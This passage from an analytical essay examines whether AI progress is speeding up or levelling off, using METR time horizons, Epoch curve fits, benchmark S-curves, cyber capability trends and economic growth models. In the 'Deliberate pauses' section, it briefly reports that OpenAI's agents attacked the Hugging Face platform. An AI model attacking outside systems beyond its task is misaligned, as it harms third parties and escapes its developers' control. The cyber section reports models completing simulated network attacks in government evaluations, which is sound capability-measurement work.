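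Errors in the human task times don't explain it either, as far as anyone can test. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for the uncertainty in times based on only a few people. One kind of systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks take a typical professional longer than recorded, and the horizon has grown faster than the chart shows.

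The speed-up is visible in the round figures that Lee gives for four leading models. The last column comes from comparing each model with the one above it:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

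Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder between 2 and 30 minutes in length, so the step from GPT-4 to o1 crossed the easiest stretch of the scale. Models took 21 months to cross it, then covered the harder stretch above 40 minutes about twice as fast. Their result makes the acceleration more impressive. The last row is very uncertain, however, because the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The implied doubling time since GPT-5 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 8 months, and Lee warns that the apparent acceleration in that period may be a statistical artifact.

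### Epoch's test of eight curves

To study whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates real forecasting by using only earlier data to predict later results. For METR's horizons, it first fitted every curve to the data up to January 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of later models. It then added one data point, refitted the curves and repeated the process to the end of the series. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of each cutoff. Epoch chose that period beforehand, as a compromise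 between forecasting usefully far ahead and having enough data.

Because a single unusual model could decide the ranking, Epoch also removed data points one at a time, or in blocks of 10% for daily data. It counted any curve that overtook the winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. Epoch repeated the analysis with the data prepared in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of three companies. The overall conclusions stayed the same.

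On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. A new component that arrived in 2024 and then produced steady gains could explain this pattern without continued acceleration. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. The pair of lines also relies on hindsight, since no forecaster in early 2024 knew that a new kind of model was coming.

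A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would have been hard to detect. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. Epoch cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

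If reasoning training caused the whole speed-up and then stopped producing gains, growth in METR's time horizon would slow from about 4.1 doublings a year back to about 1.8, which is still more than a threefold increase a year. The horizon would plateau only if the older sources of progress stopped producing gains too.

### Large investments without large jumps

AI progress became somewhat faster in 2025 but made no very large jump, even though new components might be expected to produce visible steps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have taken METR's horizon to eight hours by August. Companies had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two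 hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

His estimates are hard to reconcile with METR's later figure of 89 days since 2024. The difference comes partly from the new task suite and partly from models released after August 2025. Both sets of estimates show that progress sped up, but they differ on whether the change was modest or dramatic.

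Greenblatt's observation is good evidence that a big increase in one input doesn't directly produce a jump in capability. OpenAI's loss figures may explain part of it, since the larger training runs before 2026 seem to have improved its base models only a little. Companies also release several models a year, which smooths the curve because the public sees a large advance in instalments.

Marcus pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview, a similar case, looked like a leap on METR's chart but sat near the trend on the broader ECI. He suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools, such as code interpreters and programs that check a model's work, and less from larger models. If so, tools are another source of progress with its own limit, because a model gains much more from its first code interpreter than from a second. But Marcus doesn't measure how much tools contributed, and one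 model near the trend can't show that the trend will continue.

A smooth total says little about the future in any case, because it can stay smooth while its last component levels off.

### Money, chips and power

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel finds that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is now running short of new, high-quality data. The panel also finds that compute for frontier models costs too much, and that investment in data centres and chips has outgrown earlier booms and is straining supplies of energy and fresh water. It finds that the economic benefits do not yet show up in macroeconomic data or company returns.

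Older estimates from Epoch AI suggest how soon cost could limit the growth of training compute. In 2024 it estimated that frontier training compute had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $100 million in 2023 to about $46 billion in 2030 and $3.7 trillion in 2035. The last figure is more than a tenth of annual US economic output, so spending growth has to slow well before then. If spending stopped growing altogether, training compute would still rise about 1.9-fold a year, as long as computation per dollar kept improving at the old rate.

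Electricity and chip production set limits at around the same time. Another Epoch AI study from 2024 concluded that training runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, they would reach that size in about 2029, just over six years after GPT-4. The study estimated what companies could build, but local opposition may stop them from building it. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

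In Constantin's account, the AI100 panel expects future gains to come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning rather than from scale. Its claim that scaling has reached its limits is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, which show pretraining improving faster in 2026 than at any time since GPT-4. Both could be right if pretraining still works but is becoming too expensive. How long scaling continues would then depend on whether AI earns enough to pay for it, much as the airspeed record depended on whether anyone would pay for a faster aircraft. The panel judges that "AI is not yet paying its way".

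METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR added that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. Outsiders can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

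### Progress on real research tasks

OpenAI's records of its own research give more direct evidence about progress outside the benchmarks, and they show no plateau between March and October 2026. Over that period, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam argues that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind its performance on benchmarks. For the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, he finds that estimates derived from the ECI and METR's trend are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

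Both descriptions can be true. Suppose that success follows METR's logistic formula and that the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. OpenAI's percentages then imply:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moves. These estimates rest on only two success rates per date, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to much shorter tasks than those on which the success rates were measured. Still, they show how agents could get much better at hard tasks while remaining unreliable on easy ones. In METR's own suite, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. On real work, though, reliability may already have been slow to improve, and most companies would need it before letting an agent work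 unsupervised.

### Deliberate pauses

Companies can also flatten the curve deliberately. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported that August. At one doubling every 89 days, a complete two-week halt would leave the time horizon about 10% below trend, far too little to see on METR's chart. A six-month halt would leave it two doublings behind and could easily be mistaken for the top of an S-curve, although it would not be evidence of a technical limit.

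OpenAI has also proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they can better understand and monitor their models. It expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace of 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months, so a limit there would take effect long before chips or power run short, by most estimates.

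## Splitting AI capability into domains and tasks

Forecasters can split AI progress by the kind of work, such as coding, driving or legal writing, instead of by its sources. If each domain had its own S-curve with its own ceiling, those curves would show where progress was about to level off. Scores on individual tests follow S-curves, but a single steady trend in ability would also produce those curves.

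### Many S-curves from one straight line

Epoch AI's formula gives a model of capability C an expected score of σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α. If capability rises by a constant amount v each year, the score follows

σ(αv(t − t₀))

The score p follows a logistic curve over time, with its midpoint at the date t₀ when capability equals difficulty. A forecaster can turn this curve back into a straight line by converting each score to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success.

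ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, is a good example. Scores on it rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. In logits, that is a rise from −3.48 to 2.51, or about 6 units in 14 months. The odds of success doubled about every seven weeks. The next table draws a straight line through those two results and extends it by four months:

| Month | Logit | Score | Gain over two months |
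|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | −3.48 | 3.0% | |
| July 2025 | −2.62 | 6.8% | 3.8 points |
| September 2025 | −1.77 | 14.6% | 7.8 |
| November 2025 | −0.91 | 28.7% | 14.1 |
| January 2026 | −0.05 | 48.6% | 19.9 |
| March 2026 | 0.80 | 69.0% | 20.4 |
| May 2026 | 1.66 | 84.0% | 15.0 |
| July 2026 | 2.51 | 92.5% | 8.5 |
| September 2026 | 3.37 | 96.7% | 4.2 |
| November 2026 | 4.22 | 98.6% | 1.9 |

Judged by the score alone, progress appears to collapse after March 2026, even though ability rises at the same rate in every row. A saturated benchmark is therefore not evidence that ability has plateaued.

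It isn't evidence of continued progress either, because the score now barely changes as ability improves. On a test of 100 questions, going from 50 right answers to 51 is a gain of 0.04 logits, while going from 98 to 99 is a gain of 0.70. One ambiguous question near the top can therefore look like weeks of progress. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more there. If they capped scores on ARC-AGI-2 at 95%, the same two results would imply a rise of 7 units instead of 6.

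When a benchmark saturates, evaluators usually write a harder one, which then traces another S-curve. The same straight-line trend could therefore produce any number of S-curves, depending on how many tests they write. Unlike a component such as reasoning training, a new benchmark measures capability without adding to it, so counting saturated benchmarks can't show how much growth is left.

### One ability per model

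To estimate the ECI, Ho and colleagues run this reasoning in reverse, from scores to capabilities.

Suppose a new model scores 60% on a benchmark with slope 4, and a mid-range model scores 20%. Their logits differ by 1.79, so the new model is 1.79/4, or 0.45 units, more capable. On an easier benchmark with slope 2, the mid-range model scores 90% and an old model scores 50%. That gap is 2.20 logits, or 1.10 units. The new model is therefore 1.55 units more capable than the old one, even though they have no benchmark in common. The real fit leaves out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because they do little to link the benchmarks.

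The method gives each model a single ability score for everything from mathematics to understanding video. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be literally true, but the method predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models tended to beat their predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and to fall short on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in essentially the same data. The first is general capability, and he named the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

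Assuming a single ability still allows domains to improve at different speeds, as long as they speed up and slow down together. Suppose that ability in one domain rises k times as fast as general capability, so that it equals kC + c. The expected score becomes σ(α(kC + c − D)), which has the same form as before with a slope of αk and a different difficulty. Fitting the model would therefore give a benchmark in a faster domain a steeper slope.

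The ECI is a poor tool for finding ceilings in separate domains. Its statistical model can't represent one domain stalling while others keep improving. If vision stopped improving, new AI models would score lower than predicted on vision tests, and the fit would attribute some of that shortfall to lower general capability. The ECI would then show a mild general slowdown instead of a plateau in vision. The size of that slowdown would depend partly on how many vision tests Epoch had included, since splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight.

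### Smooth totals from sudden gains

Epoch's model produces S-shaped scores from a smooth ability. In the opposite account, sudden gains are real and the smooth trend is only their average. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a language model's knowledge consists of separate skills or facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not. It learns the most useful ones first, and their usefulness follows a power law, so that the quantum ranked k helps on a share of examples proportional to

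k^(−(s+1))

A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays for all the rest. Adding up their shares gives

reducible loss ∝ n^(−s)

The loss follows a smooth power law, even though the model learns each skill, or quantum, all at once. With s = 0.4, learning ten times as many quanta removes 60% of the remaining reducible loss, whether the number goes from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The individual steps are hard to see because later quanta each reduce the loss by much less.

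Michaud and colleagues checked that this can happen by training small networks on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples, and the hundredth most common made up about 0.05%. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the total loss fell smoothly.

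The pattern was less clear in real language models. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on about 10 million tokens across models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting the second kind of token depends on many quanta, much as some inherited traits depend on many genes. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve.

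In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate the overlapping steps. They split the change in each example's loss according to the direction in which training had moved the network's parameters. When a model learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only which digit the model was predicting, while grouping them by the split curves also revealed when it had learned to carry. At least some smooth stretches of training therefore contain separate gains that aren't visible in the total loss.

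Michaud and colleagues' model can also be tested on the speed of training. In the model, the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is useful. The loss should then fall as the number of training steps to the power −s/(s + 1), which is slower than it falls with model size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of size accurately but usually underestimates the effect of training steps. It suggests an alternative, the Domino model, in which common training methods learn the nth skill after a time proportional to n. The loss would then fall as fast with training steps as with model size, which seems closer to published results.

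The largest test comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They carried out more than 110 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. For each token in a validation set, they fitted a falling S-curve to the loss:

loss ≈ final level + drop·[1 − σ(λ(x − τ))]

Here x is the number of training steps, τ is the moment when the model learns the token, and λ sets how sudden the drop in loss is. The loss on a given token tended to drop at about the same point in three runs with different random seeds, so the timing wasn't mainly noise. The drops also had similar shapes once the researchers lined them up. The values of τ followed a power law, with many drops early and fewer and fewer later. This distribution alone nearly reproduced the speed at which the total loss fell. The same held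 when the researchers varied the amount of data or the size of the model.

Wang and colleagues then gave more weight to text whose tokens were due to be learned during a chosen part of training, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. The learning times therefore capture something real about training. But a fitted S-curve has a centre even when the loss actually falls gradually or in several steps, so the fits can't show that each token depends on a single skill. Wang and colleagues describe the S-curve as a simple way to extract the main drop, and they don't claim that learning is exactly logistic.

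These results support the idea that a smooth total can consist of a huge number of small S-curves, but they do not help predict when AI progress will plateau. The S-curves are functions of training steps, data or model size rather than time, and researchers can only measure them after training. A power law also has no last skill after which progress would stop, and no bend that a forecaster could look for.

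### Waves and tides at work

If AI learns skills suddenly, workers might see it go from useless to competent at their tasks within months. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps in ordinary work. It calls progress a crashing wave if success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so that each new model makes a narrow band of longer tasks feasible. It calls progress a rising tide if success depends little on length, so that each new model does somewhat better at tasks of all lengths.

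The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote specific examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that an AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

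Overall, 60% of answers reached that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. Success fell by only 0.27 logits when a task took ten times as long. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the relationship with the data from Kwa and colleagues, the fall was 1.08 logits. The next table shows what each slope means if success is 60% on one-hour tasks:

| Time the task takes a human | MIT slope (−0.27) | Slope from METR's tasks (−1.08) |
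|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The workers' estimates of how long tasks take are rough, which makes the slope look flatter than it is. But Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks did not explain the difference either. They think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks mostly have a definite right answer, while many office tasks have several acceptable ones.

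A flat slope also changes the meaning of a doubling time. Mertens and colleagues model the logit of success as

a + δ·R + β·log₁₀ T

where R is the model's release date and T is the length of the task. At a fixed success rate, the length of task a model can do doubles every

|β|·log₁₀ 2 / δ

months. The study puts this doubling time at 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. But with a slope of −0.27, it implies a rise of only about 0.03 logits a month. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models went from 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. With METR's steeper slope of −1.08, the same monthly rise would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. So two domains can have very different doubling times when success improves equally fast in both. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates for this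 reason.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose about 14 times as fast in logits as success on these work tasks. That ratio also depends on how much difficulty varies within each set of tasks, so it doesn't show that AI improved 14 times as fast at puzzles as at work. When all the questions on a test are about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. Work tasks vary much more in difficulty, so the same gain raises the average success rate by less.

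The same variation limits what the study shows about sudden change. A flat slope means a task's length is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. AI could still go abruptly from failing to succeeding at each task, at a time unrelated to the task's length, while the average success rate rose smoothly, as the total loss does in the quantization model. Testing this would require giving the same task to a long series of models, but the study gave each example to only five. The evidence for a rising tide is therefore good for large groups of tasks but weaker for any one worker's job.

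The format may also overstate AI's ability on long tasks. GPT-5 wrote each example so that it needed no outside files, conversations or software. A rater reading a 700-word answer to a week-long problem also can't test it. Real tasks of that length usually involve finding information and correcting mistakes along the way.

Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 models will succeed on most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time at the minimum standard. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Their logistic formula also assumes a ceiling of 100%, which the data can't confirm because the fitted success rates for nearly all the tasks lie between 44% and 67%, where the curve is almost straight. If raters would never accept more than 80% of answers, for example because they disagree about what is good enough, a logistic curve with that ceiling could also rise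 from 60% to 70% in 15 months. But it would reach only about 79% by the start of 2030, compared with 92% for the curve with a 100% ceiling.

### Time horizons in nine benchmarks

METR has compared a smaller number of very different domains. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the researchers took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long the tasks take humans, and calculated time horizons from published scores. They handled self-driving separately, using the distance that Tesla's system covers before a driver has to take over. This was the picture in mid-2025:

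| Domain | 50% time horizon | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla self-driving | not directly comparable | doubling about every 20 months |

In computer use, AI was far behind but improving at a similar rate. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at one doubling every four months, which matches METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* shows how simple these tasks were using OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark on which people needed a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet AI could also quickly find information in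 texts that would take most people days to read. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Self-driving is the clearest case of a slower rate. At 20 months per doubling, five years bring an eightfold improvement, compared with about 33,000-fold at four months per doubling. But the data cover only Tesla and come from drivers who volunteer them. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, so Tesla's pace may not be typical of self-driving.

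METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is weak evidence against the idea that some domains had already levelled off by 2025. For some benchmarks, METR had only overall scores and assumed that success fell with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks. The doubling time depends on that rate, which can be very different elsewhere, as the MIT data show. Many task lengths were also rough estimates. For example, Thomas Kwa estimated one set by timing himself on 28 mathematics questions. The method failed for video because questions about long videos were hardly more difficult than questions about short ones.

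The choice of benchmarks could also hide slow domains, because researchers can't rule out a plateau in a domain that has no good test. METR points out that people may build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out.

### Cyber tasks

Cybersecurity has been measured several times, and more carefully than most domains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long its cyber tasks would take an expert and finds the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*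 reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends, but AISI could not yet tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and separately estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The two groups used different success thresholds, so the small gap between 4.7 and 5.7 months means little.

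AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period and at the same 80% threshold. The difference between cyber and software is much smaller than the difference between AISI's two estimates for cyber, made three months apart. This uncertainty is too large to say that either field is improving faster than the other.

Saturation is a problem here too. AISI has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon, though it has found that models keep improving well beyond that limit. Capability was still rising on a harder test, in which models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network with no active defences. A newer version of Mythos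 Preview completed one such network in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

AISI reports that models have far surpassed experts with PhDs on its biology questions and are quickly catching up on chemistry. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, so part of the difference may be that the biology questions were harder for humans.

### Do benchmark tasks resemble work?

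All the evidence on time horizons is weakened because its tasks are easier to set up and score than most real work. Witkin makes the most detailed criticism of METR's tasks in *Against the METR graph*, and concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

Witkin relies partly on METR's own analysis. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes or a single mistake is costly. No model in their data succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to real software engineering. This is a strong argument about how capable AI was in early 2025, but a weaker one against the trend, since performance can start low and still improve quickly.

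Some of METR's tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in HCAST, the largest of METR's three task sets, with METR's published notes. Eleven families had public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks. If newer models had memorised more of the answers, the trend would look too steep. But AISI and Lyptus also found rapid growth since 2024 in separate studies, so memorised answers on METR's tasks are unlikely to explain most of the growth.

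Witkin is most critical of how METR timed humans. Each HCAST task had about three successful attempts, mainly by people from METR employees' professional networks, who earned $50 to $100 an hour and so had a reason to work slowly. The small sample is a problem for individual tasks. The hourly pay is a smaller problem because METR also gave bonuses for speed. The fastest person on a task received the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took, which could be more than they would earn by working slowly. An error that lengthened every recorded time by the same factor would also leave the doubling time unchanged.

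None of these replies addresses the worry about realism, because AISI and Lyptus test self-contained tasks too. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field but says it doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in rate. Naam believes the gap is also a difference in rate.

### Level, rate or ceiling

Domains can differ in their level, their rate of improvement or their ceiling. In the next table, the baseline domain has a 100-minute horizon that doubles every four months. The table compares it with three others. One starts with a horizon 50 times shorter, one doubles every 20 months, and one follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes.

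| Domain | Start | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1.7 hours | 13 hours | 107 hours | 853 hours |
| Lower level | 2 minutes | 16 minutes | 2.1 hours | 17 hours |
| Slower rate | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Ceiling | 1.7 hours | 7.8 hours | 15 hours | 16 hours |

The domain that starts lowest ranks last for over a year, but by the third year it has overtaken both the slow domain and the one with a ceiling. A lower starting level causes a fixed delay, while a slower growth rate causes a growing delay that a forecaster can still describe with an exponential. Separate S-curves would be informative only if the domains had different ceilings, because those would determine which domains stop improving and at what level.

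There is very strong evidence that AI's level of capability differs between domains. The rate of progress probably differs too, and self-driving is the best example, but some of the apparent differences arise because success falls more steeply with task length in some domains than in others. In the MIT data, newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families. Whether the ceilings differ is unknown. None of these studies estimates a ceiling for any domain, so they can't be used to forecast when progress in a particular kind of work will level off.

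A long delay in a domain is not evidence of a ceiling. Computers surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997 but not at Go until 2016. Poor results can also come from an obstacle that engineers can remove. In OSWorld's analysis of 550 failures, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the model had planned the right steps. To show a ceiling, researchers would need a fair test on which scores levelled off well below perfect over several generations of better models with suitable tools. METR had too few domains with short time horizons to tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

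## How S-curves in separate sectors add up to economic growth

If AI stays bad at one kind of work, that work may barely slow economic growth or may hold back every other sector, depending on how much the other sectors need it. Economists describe this dependence with an aggregator, the rule by which the outputs of separate sectors combine into one total. The aggregator alone can determine whether a given set of S-curves adds up to slowing, steady or accelerating growth.

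### Five sectors and three totals

In a hypothetical economy, five equal sectors each produce one unit. AI raises each sector's productivity tenfold along an S-curve, and each S-curve finishes before the next one starts. In the table, the number in brackets is the factor by which the latest sector's gain multiplies total output.

| Sectors finished | Outputs added | Outputs multiplied | Sectors need each other |
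|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.8 (×2.8) | 1.58 (×1.58) | 1.22 (×1.22) |
| 2 | 4.6 (×1.64) | 2.51 (×1.58) | 1.56 (×1.28) |
| 3 | 6.4 (×1.39) | 3.98 (×1.58) | 2.17 (×1.39) |
| 4 | 8.2 (×1.28) | 6.31 (×1.58) | 3.57 (×1.64) |
| 5 | 10 (×1.22) | 10 (×1.58) | 10 (×2.8) |

The first total is the sum of the outputs, divided by five so that it starts at 1. Each sector's tenfold rise adds 1.8, which is a shrinking share of the total. The second total is the fifth root of the product of the outputs, so each tenfold rise multiplies it by 10^(1/5), or about 1.58. If the rises are evenly spaced in time, the second total grows exponentially on average.

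The third total is the harmonic mean of the outputs x₁ to x₅:

total = 5 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ + 1/x₄ + 1/x₅)

The denominator of this fraction starts at 5 and falls by 0.9 each time a sector rises. The first rise makes little difference to output, but the last one cuts the denominator from 1.4 to 0.5, which multiplies output by 2.8. The harmonic mean suits sectors that depend on each other, as a hospital with instant diagnoses still needs nurses. A slow sector that limits total output this way is called a weak link.

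All three totals belong to one family, the constant-elasticity or CES aggregator:

total = [(x₁^ρ + … + x₅^ρ)/5]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one sector's output can replace another's. It is infinite for the sum, 1 for the product and 0.5 for the harmonic mean. At σ = 0.3, the five steps multiply output by 1.10, 1.13, 1.19, 1.34 and 5.06, so most of the gain comes from the last sector.

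The example assumes that all sectors have the same size and ceiling, that no new products appear, that progress in one sector doesn't speed up the others, and that workers stay in their sectors. If workers could move freely, the harmonic mean would rise by factors of 1.34, 1.41, 1.52, 1.69 and 2.05. Growth would still accelerate, but less sharply, because workers would leave the automated sectors for the slow ones. By the time four sectors had finished, 44% of all workers would be in the fifth.

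The weights are fixed too, although actual prices change as sectors grow. If statisticians kept valuing output at the original prices, they would get the figures in the "added" column even in an economy of weak links. After the first sector's rise, they would report 2.8 times as much output when people were only 1.22 times better off. Statistical agencies update their price weights to limit this error.

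### Together or decades apart

The order of the sectors doesn't affect these results, but their spacing in time does. Suppose that each sector takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain. The next table shows the fastest annual growth that the total reaches:

| Time between sectors | Outputs multiplied | Sectors need each other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 2 years | 19% | 21% |
| 5 years | 10% | 14% |
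| 20 years | 5% | 12% |

When all five sectors rise together, total output jumps tenfold however their outputs are combined, because no sector lags behind. When the rises come 20 years apart and the sectors' outputs are multiplied together, growth averages only 2.3% a year, even though each sector goes through the same transformation. That rate is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth in a rich country.

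If sector outputs are combined with a harmonic mean, long gaps between the sectors' S-curves delay the jump in growth but don't prevent it. Growth peaks at about 2% a year during the first sector's rise and at 12% during the last sector's rise, 80 years later. If the outputs are added instead, growth peaks at 12% during the first rise and at about 2% during the last.

### What four growth models assume

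Economists have built these ideas into full models of automation, usually replacing the five sectors with thousands of small tasks or a continuous range of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. Its central assumption is that the tasks machines can do and the tasks only people can do are complements, meaning production needs both. As automated goods become cheap, spending shifts towards whatever remains expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

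In this model, automation can continue indefinitely without speeding up economic growth. BBVA OpenMind describes the model as a way to reconcile AI with a constant long-run growth rate. Growth can still explode if AI takes over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, ideally measured by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. In their model, machines can do every task below a frontier that advances exponentially. Growth depends on how many tasks lie far above that frontier.

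If the complexity of tasks has no upper limit and the tail is of a suitable shape, a constant share of the remaining tasks falls to machines each year. With capital plentiful enough, long-run growth is

automation rate / (1 − σ)

Korinek and Suh set the automation rate at 1% a year and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) at 0.5, which gives 2% growth. Exponential technological progress therefore produces only ordinary economic growth in their model, because the remaining tasks are increasingly hard to automate.

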